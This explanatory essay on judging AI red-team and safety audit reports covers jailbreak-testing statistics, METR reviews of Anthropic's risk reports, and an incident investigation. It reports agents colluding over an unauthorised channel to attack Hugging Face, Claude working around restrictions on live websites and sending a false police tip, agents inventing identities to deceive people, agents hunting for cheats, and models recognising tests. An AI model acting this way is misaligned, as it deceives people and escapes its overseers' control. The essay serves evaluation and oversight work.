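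To rule out more than a 10% chance that an attacker succeeds within 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 28,000 independent attempts that all fail. At that 10% threshold, they generally need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. This is feasible for automated attacks on a chatbot but impractical for people working by hand.

One success in 300 attempts would raise the upper limit only from 1% to about 1.6%. But that success may matter far more in practice, because an attacker who learns the method can use it again.

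All these figures are too optimistic when the attempts resemble each other. If the 300 attempts were 30 rewordings each of ten basic ideas, and the rewordings made little difference, the team in effect tested only ten ideas. The upper limit on the share of such ideas that work is then about 26%.

These limits also understate the risk when the testers are weaker than the attackers, because they apply only to attempts like the testers' own. If real attackers succeed five times as often, a limit of 1% per attempt becomes 5%, and at that rate 20 tries give them a 64% chance of at least one success. The gap can be much larger, as Nasr and colleagues found when they adapted their attacks to each defence.

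The model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. More attempts won't correct for this if the model recognises every one as a test.

When OpenAI tested its dots agents, its attacking program made 2,638 adaptive attempts and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.11%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts could still have a 68% chance of success. A report should therefore give the number of attempts, the number of distinct methods and the hours of skilled work, because a finding of "no successful attack" means little without them.

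### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

The same questions are useful for outside reviews that don't involve attacking a model. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

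The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version of the report also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

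Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk, which weakens the conclusion considerably. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the methods always produce a reassuring result when the risk is low, and do so 80% of the time when it is high, a reassuring result lowers that chance only to about 17%. If they produce one only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the chance falls to about 2%.

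A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capability also goes out of date when a stronger model arrives. METR's review covered the situation in July, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by the time METR published it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. The terms gave Anthropic more control over publication than it used, and a reader should record both the terms and the outcome.

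METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated how much AI development had accelerated, according to KSL. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so access doesn't explain every difference between them. Still, someone who had read only Anthropic's public report would probably have missed the acceleration.

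### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) had the narrower purpose of establishing what the AI agents did in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and why. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation used an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

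OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, their collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. They didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how much of the affected systems the agents compromised. The report is therefore good evidence of how the models behaved during one week, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI has fixed the cause.

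The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 selected transcripts, then invited them back twice after they raised concerns about the data. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

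The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of model credits, or about $67,000 for each day on site. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits free. Many evaluators couldn't have afforded them, so the work depended on OpenAI's donation.

The team used AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made serious mistakes, including missing a large amount of data in an early analysis, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They found no specific case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A second model from another developer could have provided a useful check, though it might have made some of the same mistakes.

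The team checked for missing data by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the messages. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the collection contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A red-team report could usefully include a similar check, such as tracing a random sample of claimed attempts back to the logs.

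OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Few testers are this open about such pressure, so a report without a similar admission did not necessarily involve less of it.

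### Whether the test itself was safe

The Hugging Face incident began as a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. This is often the right way to measure capability, but it requires effective containment.

Other organisations have had similar problems. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic looked for cases of its own after the breach and found three. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that agents in UK AISI's tests invented human identities and used them to deceive people.

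In a longer account published on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

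Cutting off internet access is a sensible default, but it stops the model from downloading tools that a real attacker would use, and an obviously artificial network may make the test easier to recognise. Cutting off access also doesn't guarantee isolation. The agents in the Hugging Face incident first communicated through a shared store of software packages inside OpenAI's test system, so testers need to check every service that several agents can reach.

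The tasks need checking too. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an accidentally impossible task. Making sure every task has a solution improves the measurement and may remove one cause of dangerous behaviour.

Evaluators' own security also matters. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of free model credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice because it was accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages during large tests. The stolen credits applied only to public models, but the same lapse with an unreleased model could have been much worse.

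A report should explain how the testers contained the model, who watched the logs, and how quickly someone could stop the test. If the model escaped, the report also needs to state whether it could have found answers online, because that might make its score meaningless.

### Levels of assurance, and objections to them

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. The AALs are easy to confuse with the three access levels, which describe only what access testers received.

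At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their assessment is mostly limited to a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at risks across the whole organisation. Auditors at AAL-3 would take still less on trust, and those at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends that all frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the leading few reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet possible.

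These limits apply to the Hugging Face investigation too. OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction, which is reasonable but not conclusive evidence.

The paper's most useful idea for red-team reports is that findings should have expiry conditions. The conclusion about the 300 attempts could lapse after any material change, or when someone publishes a new attack that works. It should also have an expiry date. A customer who finds the report a year later could then tell whether it still applied.

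Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, makes a more basic objection to talk of auditing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), where she argues that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Giving an audit a formal level could make its conclusions look more scientific than they are.

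This is a strong objection to confident ratings of loss-of-control risk. It is weaker against jailbreak tests, because a developer can make a precise claim about their results, for example that no team with AL2 access found a universal jailbreak in 20 days. An outsider can check that claim, even if people disagree about how much safety that level of resistance provides.

A high level also wouldn't guarantee good work, since an unskilled team with excellent access can still miss things. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs recalls security audits in which two people found real problems in the areas they reached, and calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". The paper warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and proposes accreditation and a body to audit the auditors. FedRAMP's trouble with its accredited assessors suggests that such a body would be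 necessary.

The levels seem worth using as a description of an audit's depth, provided that nobody treats them as a grade for the model.

### A checklist for a finished report

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the result doesn't support a decision about the product on sale. The answers to the other questions affect how much weight to give the result.

- Did the testers attack the deployed version, with the same safeguards and tools?
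- Did they attack the safeguards, or only measure capability or review documents?
- Does the report state their access level, including any use of reasoning traces, filter verdicts or internals?
- Did they have at least 20 business days with a working system, and does the report give the size of the team?
- Does it list what was out of scope, including anything the team dropped along the way?
- Could the testers publish unfavourable findings, and does a redaction statement explain what is missing?
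- Did someone outside the developer retest each fix often enough, with new variations?
- For a clean result, does the report give the number of attempts and distinct methods, so that a reader can apply the rule of three?
- Did the testers contain the model, monitor it and report any escape?
- Does the report state when its conclusions expire?
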